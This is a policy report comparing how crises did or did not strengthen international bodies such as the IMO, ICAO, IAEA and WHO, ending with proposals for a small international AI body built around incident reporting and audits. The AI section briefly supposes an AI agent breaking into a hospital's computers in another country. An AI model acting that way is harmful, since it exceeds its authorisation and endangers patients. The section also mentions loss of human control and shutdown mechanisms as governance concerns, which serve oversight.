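### Security in ships and ports

The IMO had taken limited action against terrorism before 2001. After gunmen seized the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985 and killed a passenger, it issued voluntary security guidelines. In 1988 its members adopted a convention, in force from 1992, on prosecuting such crimes, but neither it nor the guidelines required ports to prevent attacks.

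In November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York and Washington, the IMO's Assembly called for a review of maritime security. On 12 December 2002, a conference of SOLAS parties adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, together with a new SOLAS chapter that made the code's main part compulsory. Governments had until 1 January 2004 to object. Too few did to stop it, and the code came into force on 1 July that year.

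The code requires ships above a certain size on international voyages to have a security plan, a trained security officer and a certificate from the flag state. Ports that serve these ships must assess their own security weaknesses and adopt a security plan that their government approves. Governments also set one of three security levels, which determines how strict the checks are.

Attaching the code to SOLAS was convenient because the convention already bound countries with nearly all of the world's merchant tonnage and allowed new chapters by tacit acceptance. But a treaty about safety at sea was a less obvious place for rules about fences and guards on land. The drafters limited the code to places where ships and ports meet, and left the rest of the port area to non-binding guidance that the IMO later wrote with the International Labour Organization. The states that would have to follow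 the new chapter adopted it themselves, so the extension to ports was deliberate delegation, not a reinterpretation of the old treaty by a court or staff.

The United States was the main force behind the timetable. Its Coast Guard brought detailed proposals to the IMO, and in November 2002, weeks before the conference, Congress passed a law with many of the same requirements. American officials warned that ships arriving from ports without proper security could face delays or be turned away. This gave any country that exported goods to the United States a strong incentive to comply, even if it did not think its own ports were in danger.

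By the IMO's count, about 86 percent of ships and 69 percent of declared port facilities had approved security plans when the rule took effect, and the figure for ports rose to almost 90 percent within about five weeks. This was quick for a rule adopted less than two years earlier. But the figures came from governments. An approved plan did not show that guards were checking anyone at the gate, and the IMO had no inspectors to find out whether they were.

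Shipping responded to 9/11 much as aviation did, where ICAO also used existing powers within months while a new treaty took many years. IMO members updated the 1988 convention on maritime crimes in 2005, but the changes needed ratification and came into force only in July 2010. The short-window theory explains the speed of the security code quite well, as long as a fast procedure already exists when the window opens.

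### From voluntary to compulsory audits

The IMO relies on governments to inspect their ships and punish violations of its rules. Some flag states do this badly, partly because owners choose where to register and may prefer a lenient country. Weak supervision drew more attention after two old tankers, the Erika in 1999 and the Prestige in 2002, broke up and polluted the coasts of France and Spain.

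In 2005 the Assembly adopted a voluntary audit scheme, in which auditors from other member states check how well a government carries out its duties under the main IMO treaties. Members agreed in 2009 to make the audits mandatory, and the change took effect on 1 January 2016. ICAO's safety audits had also gone from voluntary to mandatory, about 17 years earlier.

ICAO relies on a separate agreement with each government to conduct its audits, but the IMO's members wrote the duty to accept audits into SOLAS, MARPOL and several other treaties, mostly by tacit acceptance. This gives the IMO's audits a firmer basis in treaty law, although auditors still need the government's cooperation. Poor results bring no harsher consequences than they do under ICAO. The government must produce a plan to correct the problems, but the IMO cannot fine it or ban its ships, and does not publish scores that would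 let passengers or cargo owners compare countries.

The change took ten years and did not follow any single disaster. The accidents may have helped to start it, but by 2016, 13 years had passed since the Prestige sank. Once members had a voluntary scheme and a procedure for amending the treaties, they could continue without a new crisis.

### Have the rules reduced oil spills?

Tankers spill much less oil than they did 50 years ago. Accidental spills of more than 700 tonnes averaged about 25 a year in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s and fewer than two in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, the tanker industry's spill response organization.

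MARPOL does not account for the whole decline. Large spills fell from 32 in 1979 to four in 1982, before MARPOL came into force. Some owners were already building tankers to the 1978 design rules, but the oil trade also shrank sharply then, so there were fewer loaded tankers at sea. The later decline is more impressive because spills kept falling while trade grew again. Better navigation, inspections in foreign ports and oil companies' own checks on the tankers they hire probably all contributed.

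The evidence for particular rules is stronger. A MARPOL amendment adopted in March 1992, and in force 16 months later, required new tankers to have double hulls, which add a second layer of steel around the cargo tanks. In a 2011 study of US accident records, Yip, Talley and Jin found that double hulls reduced the size of tanker spills by 62 percent on average. The IMO deserves only part of the credit, because the United States had already required double hulls in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez disaster in Alaska. The IMO then extended a similar rule to ships that never visited American ports.

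MARPOL was also meant to reduce the oil that tankers discharged deliberately while cleaning their tanks. Accident counts leave this oil out. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated that shipping put 1.47 million tonnes of oil into the sea in 1981 and 0.57 million in 1989. The estimates are rough, but the timing of the drop fits MARPOL better than the accident figures do. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found in 1994 that tanker owners had widely ignored limits on discharges at sea, where nobody was watching, but almost always installed the equipment MARPOL required. An inspector can see in port whether a ship has separate ballast tanks, and a shipyard or insurer may refuse to deal with an owner who leaves them out.

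### The net-zero framework and the limits of silence

Tacit acceptance makes it easier to bring an adopted rule into force, but governments must still adopt the rule first. The IMO's attempt to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions from ships failed at the adoption stage.

Shipping produces about three percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO's members set a target of net zero by or around 2050. In April 2025 the MEPC voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft Net-Zero Framework as a new chapter of MARPOL's annex on air pollution. Its main elements were a fuel standard and a price on emissions (IMO (2025)). Each ship would have to cut its fuel's emissions per unit of energy to meet two targets, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed either target would buy "remedial units", at $100 per tonne for emissions between the two targets and $380 per tonne for emissions above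 the looser one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

The drafters relied on tacit acceptance. If members adopted the framework in October 2025, it could come into force 16 months later, in 2027, before the first monitoring year began on 1 January 2028. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by BIMCO, a large shipowners' association, says the schedule left no room for delay.

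At the October meeting the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance instead, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. MARPOL allows this if the committee chooses it when adopting an amendment. Two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, would then have had to accept the framework before it took effect. BIMCO thought this might never happen, or might happen only after some dates in the text had passed.

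The committee never voted on this proposal. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reports that China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay, and that Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained. Adoption would have needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so the supporters had reason to fear losing. Even if the committee had adopted the framework, states with half of the world's tonnage could have blocked it by objecting.

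American pressure played a part. Before the meeting, three US cabinet secretaries had said they were considering responding to the framework with sanctions, higher port fees and a ban on ships entering American ports. The Trump administration also threatened tariffs on the framework's supporters, according to E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*. But BIMCO points out that many states had already abstained in April, so support was weak before the campaign peaked. The framework would also have cost shipowners far more than most MARPOL amendments, and cleaner fuels were scarce.

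The procedure still worked for a rule that few governments opposed. The October adjournment had also delayed a plan for stricter limits on air pollution in the North-East Atlantic, which was in the same package. Members adopted it separately at their spring meeting in 2026, to take effect on 1 September 2027, exactly 16 months after the meeting ended (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)).

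The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, but members spent the day on more negotiation and held no vote. At a working group the week before, several delegations had argued that mandatory contributions fall outside MARPOL's air pollution annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that the parties could include them.

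Members agreed on an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would later split in two, without specifying how strict the targets would be. Companies that missed them could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. The United States still opposes any mandatory price and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

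The new rules would come into force in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that governments will later have to cooperate on guidelines and on certifying fuels. Tonga warned that the outline only postpones the main disputes until the next session, in April 2027.

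## Crises that did not strengthen international organizations

The IMO's members have worked for years on a carbon price for ships without a sudden disaster to hurry them. Sudden disasters often change little too. This is easy to overlook because people who write an organization's history mostly start from its current powers and work back to the crisis that preceded them.

Cases in which a crisis strengthened an international organization cannot, on their own, show what caused the change. For example, if a draft was ready before every successful reform, but drafts were ready just as often before reforms that failed, having a draft would not explain the successes. Organizations often fail to grow after a crisis. In Debre and Dijkstra's study of COVID-19, most gained neither new tasks nor new instruments.

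Four failures, on hijacking, biological weapons, nuclear smuggling and reactor safety, are documented well enough to compare with the successes. A treaty amendment on nuclear security eventually succeeded, but so slowly that it is worth comparing with the failures.

### Sanctions for sheltering hijackers

The hijacking conventions of 1970 and 1971 set no penalty for governments that sheltered hijackers. *Concerted Action Against States Found in Default of their International Obligations* describes how a hijacker could still escape to a friendly country and go free. The United States wanted a further treaty under which ICAO's members would cut air services to such countries.

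*Briefing Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Stevenson)* reports that two American allies, France and West Germany, had already opposed an earlier version of this idea because of their relations with the Near East. France and the Soviet Union abstained when the ICAO Council voted to call a conference on the subject, according to JTA's *U.S. Hails ICAO for Adopting Proposal to Combat Skyjacking*.

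The Soviet Union and the Arab states were firmer opponents. In June 1972 the Soviet Union, Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia cast the only votes in ICAO's Council against an American proposal on air terrorism (JTA, *ICAO Acting on Sanctions Against Nations Harboring Air Pirates*). According to ICAO, a subcommittee then met 21 times in Washington to draft a sanctions treaty but could not agree on one. In January 1973 ICAO's Legal Committee failed to agree on the American text and put forward four separate proposals.

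By the time delegates met in Rome on 28 August 1973, hijacking had become much less common. In his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that summer, William Rogers counted one attempt in the United States in seven months, compared with 21 in the same period a year earlier. He also reported that other governments had not supported the American treaty. He thought European allies avoided firm measures against terrorism largely because they depended on Middle Eastern oil.

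Relations between Israel and the Arab states had also just worsened. On 10 August, Israel had forced a Lebanese airliner to land at one of its air bases. The ICAO Assembly, meeting in Rome at the same time as the conference, condemned Israel by 87 votes to 1 and threatened measures if it did this again, according to JTA's *ICAO Convention Condemns Israel by Vote of 87-1 for Interception*. Arab governments had wanted immediate sanctions, but they were divided and unlikely to win the required two-thirds majority.

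Britain and Switzerland proposed amending the Chicago Convention so that members would deny overflight to the airlines of any country that did not comply with the hijacking conventions. The Assembly rejected this by 39 votes to 25, with 18 abstentions, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard (1978)). Opponents argued that only the UN Security Council could authorise collective sanctions. They also asked how it would work against a country with no airline, and how appeals would work. The meetings ended on 21 September without an amendment, convention or protocol.

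A smaller group of friendly governments later tried the same idea, with little more success. In July 1978 the leaders of the G7, the seven largest Western economies, promised in Bonn to stop flights to any country that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers. Their countries carried about 70 percent of airline passengers outside the communist world. In *The Group of 7 and International Terrorism*, Blumenau (2016) finds that the governments soon realised how much a boycott could hurt them and let the declaration lapse. The failure in Rome therefore cannot be blamed only on the Soviet Union and the Arab states.

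### A biological weapons protocol that was almost finished

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but contains no verification measures, as the Arms Control Association notes. In 1995, after secret programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union became known, its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. The protocol would have created an organization to collect declarations from laboratories and factories, visit some of them and investigate suspected violations. Supporters hoped this would make governments less confident that they could hide a weapons programme.

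By 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page text full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that statements on 23 and 24 July on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states backed it as the basis for a decision that year. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the text "even with changes", which ended the negotiations.

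*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the American objections to the protocol. Chemical weapons inspectors can work from a list of plants, because only a limited number of recognisable factories make the key ingredients. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. Inspectors would see only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. The visits could also expose secrets of drug companies and of the American biodefence programme, the most extensive that any participant had described.

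These were serious technical objections, but the United States had no replacement ready and only promised to develop one. The talks might have failed even without the American statement. Mahley quoted another delegation's demand that separate export control arrangements be dissolved once the protocol took effect, which Western governments were unlikely to accept.

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but the attacks did not revive the proposed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and delegates adjourned for a year. The protocol was aimed at governments, whereas the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. The attacks also led the United States to greatly expand its biodefence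 work, which gave it more to protect from foreign inspectors.

Verification is still unresolved. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it and encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports general agreement in February that a review conference in 2027 should create another group, on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to concentrate on the duties not to acquire biological weapons and to destroy existing ones, but many others wanted a wider scope. The August session produced only a brief procedural report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026), and the last session is due to open on 7 December 2026.

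### Committee 25

On 4 February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, confessed on television to running a smuggling network for nuclear weapons technology. A week later President George W. Bush proposed a special committee of the IAEA's Board on safeguards and verification, made up of governments "in good standing with the IAEA".

The Board did not create the committee until June 2005, and Mayhew lists the conditions members had attached by then. Any interested member state could take part. The committee had two years and could only make recommendations. It could not reopen what Committee 24 had settled when it negotiated the Additional Protocol, or propose anything that might make countries more reluctant to accept that protocol.

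Committee 25, as it became known, had no draft text to work from when it began. In January 2006 the secretariat suggested expanding the laboratories that analyse environmental samples, improving access to satellite images and asking governments to share information about attempted nuclear purchases. The last proposal was directly relevant to smuggling. Delegations complained that they had received the proposals too late, and many worried about the cost. Some members blocked a plan to discuss technical questions in smaller working groups. Delegates were still asking for a programme of work in February 2007, when the chair announced that members could not agree on the wording of a single recommendation.

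Mayhew partly blames the political climate. A conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty had just ended in May 2005 after bitter arguments, fuelled in part by frustration among countries without nuclear weapons over slow disarmament. The American invasion of Iraq had also politicised the committee from the start, and developing countries resisted anything that would add to their obligations. Mayhew also stresses that the committee never had a clear problem to solve, whereas Committee 24 had started with a draft and after years of consultation.

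In September 2005, after creating Committee 25 but before the committee first met, the Board closed the loophole for countries with small quantities of nuclear material. The political climate was the same, but the secretariat had brought the Board a well-explained weakness and two ways to fix it. This suggests that the committee's lack of a clear problem mattered a lot, though the comparison is imperfect because closing the loophole was a smaller step.

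### Chernobyl and Fukushima

In the 1960s the IAEA began trying to make its safety standards legally binding, but its Board never agreed. In the 1970s it also gave up the idea of inspecting plants against those standards. According to Hibbs, it later used severe accidents to extend its influence in other ways, most successfully after Chernobyl.

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. A Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency assistance, which negotiators could build on. Governments adopted binding conventions on both subjects that September, and the notification convention came into force in October. Hibbs argues that the scale of the disaster left the Soviet Union with no political leverage. The Convention on Nuclear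 Safety followed in 1994, but it gave the IAEA no authority to make rules or verify compliance.

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Hibbs reports that the IAEA's secretariat proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, but that powerful states defeated the idea. In the action plan endorsed that September, members asked countries to host reviews voluntarily.

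Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new reactors be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Operators would also have had to upgrade existing reactors towards the same goal. The United States led the opposition, and in February 2015 the parties instead adopted the principles as the Vienna Declaration, which is not binding.

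Chernobyl had exposed the need for a duty to warn, and sending a warning cost governments little. It was less clear that compulsory reviews would have prevented the Fukushima accident, because an IAEA team had already reviewed Japan's nuclear regulation in 2007. Upgrading old reactors would have been expensive, too. Hibbs also points out that a binding minimum standard may be hard to raise later, and that an international regulator could blur each government's responsibility for its own plants.

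### Fifteen years for a nuclear security amendment

A 1980 convention requires governments to protect nuclear material, mainly during international transport. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments negotiated an amendment extending the convention to cover material in domestic use and storage, and sabotage of nuclear plants. They adopted it in July 2005, but two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it, and it came into force only in May 2016.

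Developing countries resisted, and Hibbs reports that many governments also considered the risk less acute than weapons proliferation or reactor accidents. Even the United States, which had pressed for the amendment, did not ratify it until 2015.

ICAO amended its security annex within three months of the September 11 attacks. The amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took far longer to enter into force, probably in large part because, unlike ICAO's, it needed ratifications. The delay did less damage than it might have, because the IAEA expanded its nuclear security work without waiting for the amendment.

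### Comparing successes and failures

| Case | Outcome | Gap exposed by the crisis | Text or model ready | Strongest states | Who bore the cost | Recent breakdown of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Growth | Clear | Yes | In favour | All parties, lightly | No |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Growth | Clear | Yes, by 1996 | US in favour | Countries with nuclear industries | No |
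| ICAO security audits, 2002 | Growth | Clear | Yes | US and Europe in favour | Mainly poorer countries | No |
| WHO regulations, 2005 | Growth | Clear | Yes | US in favour | Mainly poorer countries | Yes, over Iraq |
| IMF compulsory assessments, 2010 | Growth | Partly clear | Yes | In favour | Large financial centres | No |
| Rome, 1973 | None | Clear | Competing proposals | US in favour, USSR opposed | Accused states and those imposing sanctions | Yes |
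| Biological weapons, 2001 | None | Weak link to the anthrax letters | Yes | US opposed | Biodefence programmes and drug companies | No |
| Committee 25, 2005–07 | None | Unclear | No | US in favour | Developing countries, they feared | Yes |
| Fukushima, 2011–15 | None | Disputed | Yes | US among the opponents | Countries with reactors | No |
| Nuclear security amendment | Slow growth | Clear | No | US in favour | Countries with nuclear material | Yes, over Iraq |

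A clear gap in an organization's powers makes it more likely that a crisis will expand its mandate, but does not guarantee it. The delegates in Rome all knew that the hijacking conventions had no sanctions, yet they did not agree to add any. A clear gap may not be necessary either, since the IMF made its financial assessments compulsory in 2010 even though it could already discuss financial policy with every member. A crisis can also lead people to conclude that an organization has too much power, as critics of the WHO did after swine flu.

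Having a draft ready seems to affect how quickly states reach an agreement more than whether they reach one. The biological weapons protocol was the most complete draft, but it failed. After the Torrey Canyon spill, the IMO's members started with almost nothing and agreed on two treaties in under three years.

The attitude of the strongest states fits the outcomes best. None of the five clear successes went ahead against American opposition, and both reforms that the United States opposed failed. The 2025 Pandemic Agreement is a possible counterexample, because the WHO's members adopted it without the United States, but it is not yet in force. American support was not enough to guarantee success. The United States did not get the sanctions it wanted in 1973, and the IAEA committee it proposed in 2004 ended without a recommendation. The IMF's proposed amendment on capital movements in the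 1990s also failed, despite support from Britain and leading ministers.

The effect of a reform's burden is hard to separate from the effect of power, because strong states usually oppose reforms that would burden them heavily, as the United States did over biological weapons. But Germany eventually accepted the Additional Protocol despite the burden on its nuclear industry, and the largest financial centres accepted the IMF's assessments. In both cases the burden was modest compared with what those countries stood to lose from another crisis. Sanctions, such as those in the Bonn declaration, pose a different problem because they also hurt the countries that impose them.

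A breakdown of trust between blocs is the weakest of the five explanations. It clearly damaged the talks in Rome and Committee 25, but the WHO's members adopted their new health regulations in May 2005, while the conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty was failing. Many of the same governments took part in both. Distrust may matter mainly when the reform concerns the issue in dispute.

The table also leaves out how much each proposal demanded. Sanctions demanded much more than audits, and ICAO's members rejected a blacklist even when they agreed to compulsory safety audits. But this difference cannot explain the outcome after Fukushima, where the IAEA's secretariat asked for something similar to what ICAO already had. One possible reason is that a government can ban a foreign airline it considers unsafe, which gives the airline's home country a reason to accept checks, but has no comparable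 way to put pressure on a neighbouring country over a reactor.

Ten cases are far too few to test five conditions. Even if each condition could only be present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and most do not appear here. The pattern of American opposition rests on two cases. If that opposition had made no difference, there would still be about a 13 percent chance that both cases would be among the four outright failures in the ten.

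Judging the conditions after the fact is also a problem, because a gap can look clearer once governments have closed it. The failures are not a random sample either. Each involved a formal proposal that left records, so crises after which nobody proposed anything are missing. A better test would list all the major accidents, attacks and epidemics in a field and have researchers rate the conditions using only documents written before the outcome was known.

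## Designing a small international AI body so that it can grow

The founders of an organization can choose the clauses in its founding text, but not the crisis that will test it or the governments that will be in power at the time. Some clauses have to be there from the start. The IMO's members, for example, could use tacit acceptance only after they had ratified a treaty that contained it. The founders of an AI body would also have to decide whether to build on an existing one.

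### What exists in late 2026

| Body | Task | Members | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Annual report and occasional briefs, without policy prescriptions | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | UN staff within existing resources; voluntary contributions |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI | Discussion for up to two days a year | Governments, companies and others | Same as the panel |
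| Network of national AI institutes | Shared methods for testing AI | Nine countries and the EU | Britain coordinates; national institutes do the work |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Agreement on human control, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use | G20, if it agrees | Britain's AI Security Institute is drafting standards |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | International cooperation on AI and its governance | 29 founding states | Headquarters in Shanghai |

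The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that members adopted without a vote. It limits both bodies to non-military AI. UN officials cannot direct the panel's scientific work or approve its findings, and governments have less control over it than over the UN's climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, warns that if the panel is too distant from governments, its findings could become irrelevant to them. It also notes that four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

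Nearly 170 states attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found little common ground in their statements. For instance, the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law, while the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. Access to AI technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments. An AI body might therefore attract more members if it offered technical help along with its rules, as the IAEA's founders did with nuclear energy.

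The network of institutes has more technical skill but a narrower membership. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests and making results comparable. The American institute has said it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

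British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026 and wants the G20 to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions £500 million of new money, but this also pays for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). The United States did the reverse with aviation safety and was checking foreign governments before ICAO took up the idea.

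Of the five, only the Shanghai organization has a founding treaty, which 29 countries signed in July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as founders alongside China, but no Western country. The network includes the United States but not China. Only the UN and the G20 include both, and Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the British effort needs both countries on board.

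### What a small body could do first

A body could start by collecting evidence, as the UN panel does. This is cheap and does not restrict governments. It could also give later negotiators a clearly defined problem, which the IAEA's Committee 25 lacked. But the panel can only synthesise existing research, so it depends on what companies and outside scientists publish. The panel also recognises that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

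The testing standards the network is now working on would give later auditors something to check against. But ICAO had standards for half a century before it audited anyone, so audits are not guaranteed to follow.

The Manchester Compact would ask developers to report incidents quickly. Governments accepted a similar duty in the convention on nuclear accidents that they adopted five months after Chernobyl. Incident reports would give a small staff regular work and a growing body of facts. But countries or companies that report honestly could suffer for it, as countries with disease outbreaks have suffered from travel bans.

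A narrower option is a mandate limited to catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or the loss of human control over a powerful system. Rival governments might find this easier to accept, and critics would have less reason to complain of mission creep. But such events are rare, so the staff might have little to do and little chance to earn trust. Debre and Dijkstra also found that single-task organizations were less likely to expand during COVID-19.

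Incident reporting seems the best of these starting points because it produces new information and requires little from governments. It could begin with catastrophic risks and expand to other risks later.

### Chatham House's preparations for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that binding agreement on AI is close to impossible under present conditions. They do not want a crisis, but they think one could create a brief opening and recommend preparing for it.

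Governments would draft treaty texts in advance, settling the scope, main obligations and outline of enforcement. The texts would come in modules, so that negotiators could use the parts that suited the crisis. They would also contain "red lines", risks that governments had already agreed were unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a set procedure, such as reporting a threat from AI-enabled biological weapons design.

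National AI institutes would receive formal mandates to respond to crises and the money to do so. Governments would also prepare emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and let officials quickly demand data and temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, within limits set by the courts. Teams of experts from allied countries would help diagnose and contain an incident across borders. Wilkinson and colleagues think the network of institutes is the best place for these teams, and that a formal international organization may become feasible later.

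The paper also recommends emergency channels between rival governments, joint exercises, and shutdown mechanisms built into AI systems. Companies would agree in advance on how to share information in a crisis.

The institutes are a practical choice because some already have access agreements with AI companies. But teams from allied countries would probably leave out China, and an incident there might be the hardest to investigate. The evidence that preparation works is also limited. Wilkinson and colleagues base their lessons mainly on the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, which they chose for variety, not to test whether prepared governments do better.

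### Clauses that would let the body grow

A broad enabling clause would let the governing body add any task needed to prevent serious cross-border harm from AI. ICAO's Council relied on such wording to adopt its security standards. The UN panel has a small version of this clause, which lets it issue briefs "as it deems necessary". It published its first brief in September 2026, six months after its first meeting. But members can refuse to use a broad clause, as the IMO's members did with commercial shipping. Results from Heldt and colleagues suggest that a vague mandate may also encourage staff to act against members' wishes. Requiring a two-thirds vote for each new task would reduce that risk.

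Scheduled reviews would let supporters of a stronger mandate put it on the agenda without waiting for a disaster. The IMF's Board has used reviews to extend its compulsory financial assessments to more countries. But a review can also weaken or end an organization. At its session beginning in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the UN panel and the Dialogue. A safer review clause would keep the existing mandate in force unless members voted to change it.

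Technical annexes could define a reportable incident or list approved tests, and members could update them by tacit acceptance. The IMO's security code for ships and ports took effect quickly this way. The procedure does not help if members will not adopt a change at all, as happened with the IMO's carbon price. The blocking threshold also needs care. The IMO counts the tonnage of objecting states' fleets. If an AI body counted computing power instead, the United States could block any change alone, since it hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers, according to 2025 research by Epoch AI that Wilkinson and colleagues cite.

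Governments could attach protocols to the treaty before they are needed and let each country join them later. Having a draft ready helped negotiators finish the IAEA's Additional Protocol. A finished text may still fail, as the biological weapons protocol did, or it may address the wrong crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest leaving difficult questions about enforcement and burden-sharing until the treaty is about to take effect. This would make drafting easier, but it could also delay the treaty, as an unfinished annex has delayed the Pandemic Agreement.

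If the head of an AI body had the power to declare an emergency, they could warn every member and recommend temporary measures, even if the government concerned objected. The WHO's Director-General used such a power in response to Ebola in May 2026. But critics have complained about the timing of other declarations, and governments often ignore the WHO's advice. An AI body could copy the three-month limit on the WHO's recommendations. It could also have a separate committee decide whether an emergency exists, as Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest for the WHO, although a committee might be slower.

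If an AI body received its official reports from governments, the right to use outside information would matter a great deal. The body could use evidence from researchers, journalists, company employees and victims of an incident after asking the government concerned to verify it, as the WHO does with unofficial reports of outbreaks. Members may suspect, as Russia did at the IAEA, that rival intelligence services are supplying the information. The right is also weaker without access to investigate, because a government can deny the report.

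Voluntary audits would let governments see what an audit involves before they had to accept one. ICAO and the IMO both started this way. The founding text could set a date for a vote on making the audits compulsory. ICAO's experience supports a fixed date, since its members waited until after the attacks of September 2001 to make aviation security audits compulsory. The vote might fail if relations between the major powers were poor that year, so a defeat should lead to another vote a few years later instead of ending the programme.

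Finally, the body would need assured funding. ICAO's regular budget paid for its compulsory safety audits, whereas voluntary contributions to its first security plan fell short. Compulsory contributions can also disappear when a large contributor leaves, as happened at the WHO. A levy on AI developers would spread that risk, much as oil importers pay into the international fund for tanker spills. But developers would then finance the organization that checks them, so the levy would have to be compulsory and independent of what auditors found.

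### From incident reports to on-site audits

Suppose that 60 countries found a body whose only task is to collect reports of serious AI incidents. If a company in one country discovers that its AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers in another, the company's government must tell the secretariat within three days. The secretariat then warns the other members. Getting from there to on-site audits might take five more steps:

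| Step | How members decide | Votes or consent needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect incident reports | Founding treaty | Ratification by each country | Countries with leading developers may stay out |
| Widen the definition of an incident | Change to a technical annex | 40 of 60, then fewer than 21 objections | Objecting countries are not bound |
| Investigate causes and publish findings | Enabling clause | 40 of 60 | Nobody has to answer questions |
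| Audit governments that volunteer | Budget vote and a standard agreement | 31 of 60, plus each volunteer's consent | The weakest may not volunteer |
| Audit every government's oversight | Vote on a date fixed in the treaty, as an annex change | 40 of 60, then fewer than 21 objections | Objecting countries are not bound, and others may delay visits |
| Visit developers | Protocol drafted in advance | Ratification and a national law in each country | The United States or China may refuse |

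The last step is much bigger than the others. ICAO and the IMO audit governments, not airlines or shipowners. An AI body that followed their example would check whether a country had an AI regulator, qualified staff and a working system for incident reports. Visiting developers would be closer to an IAEA inspection. Auditors might compare a company's internal records with the incidents it had reported, interview engineers and repeat safety tests. Tacit acceptance might cover this if the founding treaty said so clearly, but governments probably wouldn't ratify a treaty that let other countries send inspectors into their companies by default.

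If 58 members ratified the protocol and only the United States and China refused, auditors could visit developers in 97 percent of member countries but hardly any of the leading developers. Wilkinson and colleagues say the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements. They also say China cannot accept outside access to confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves. A protocol limited to incident records and test results might be easier for both to accept, though it would verify less.

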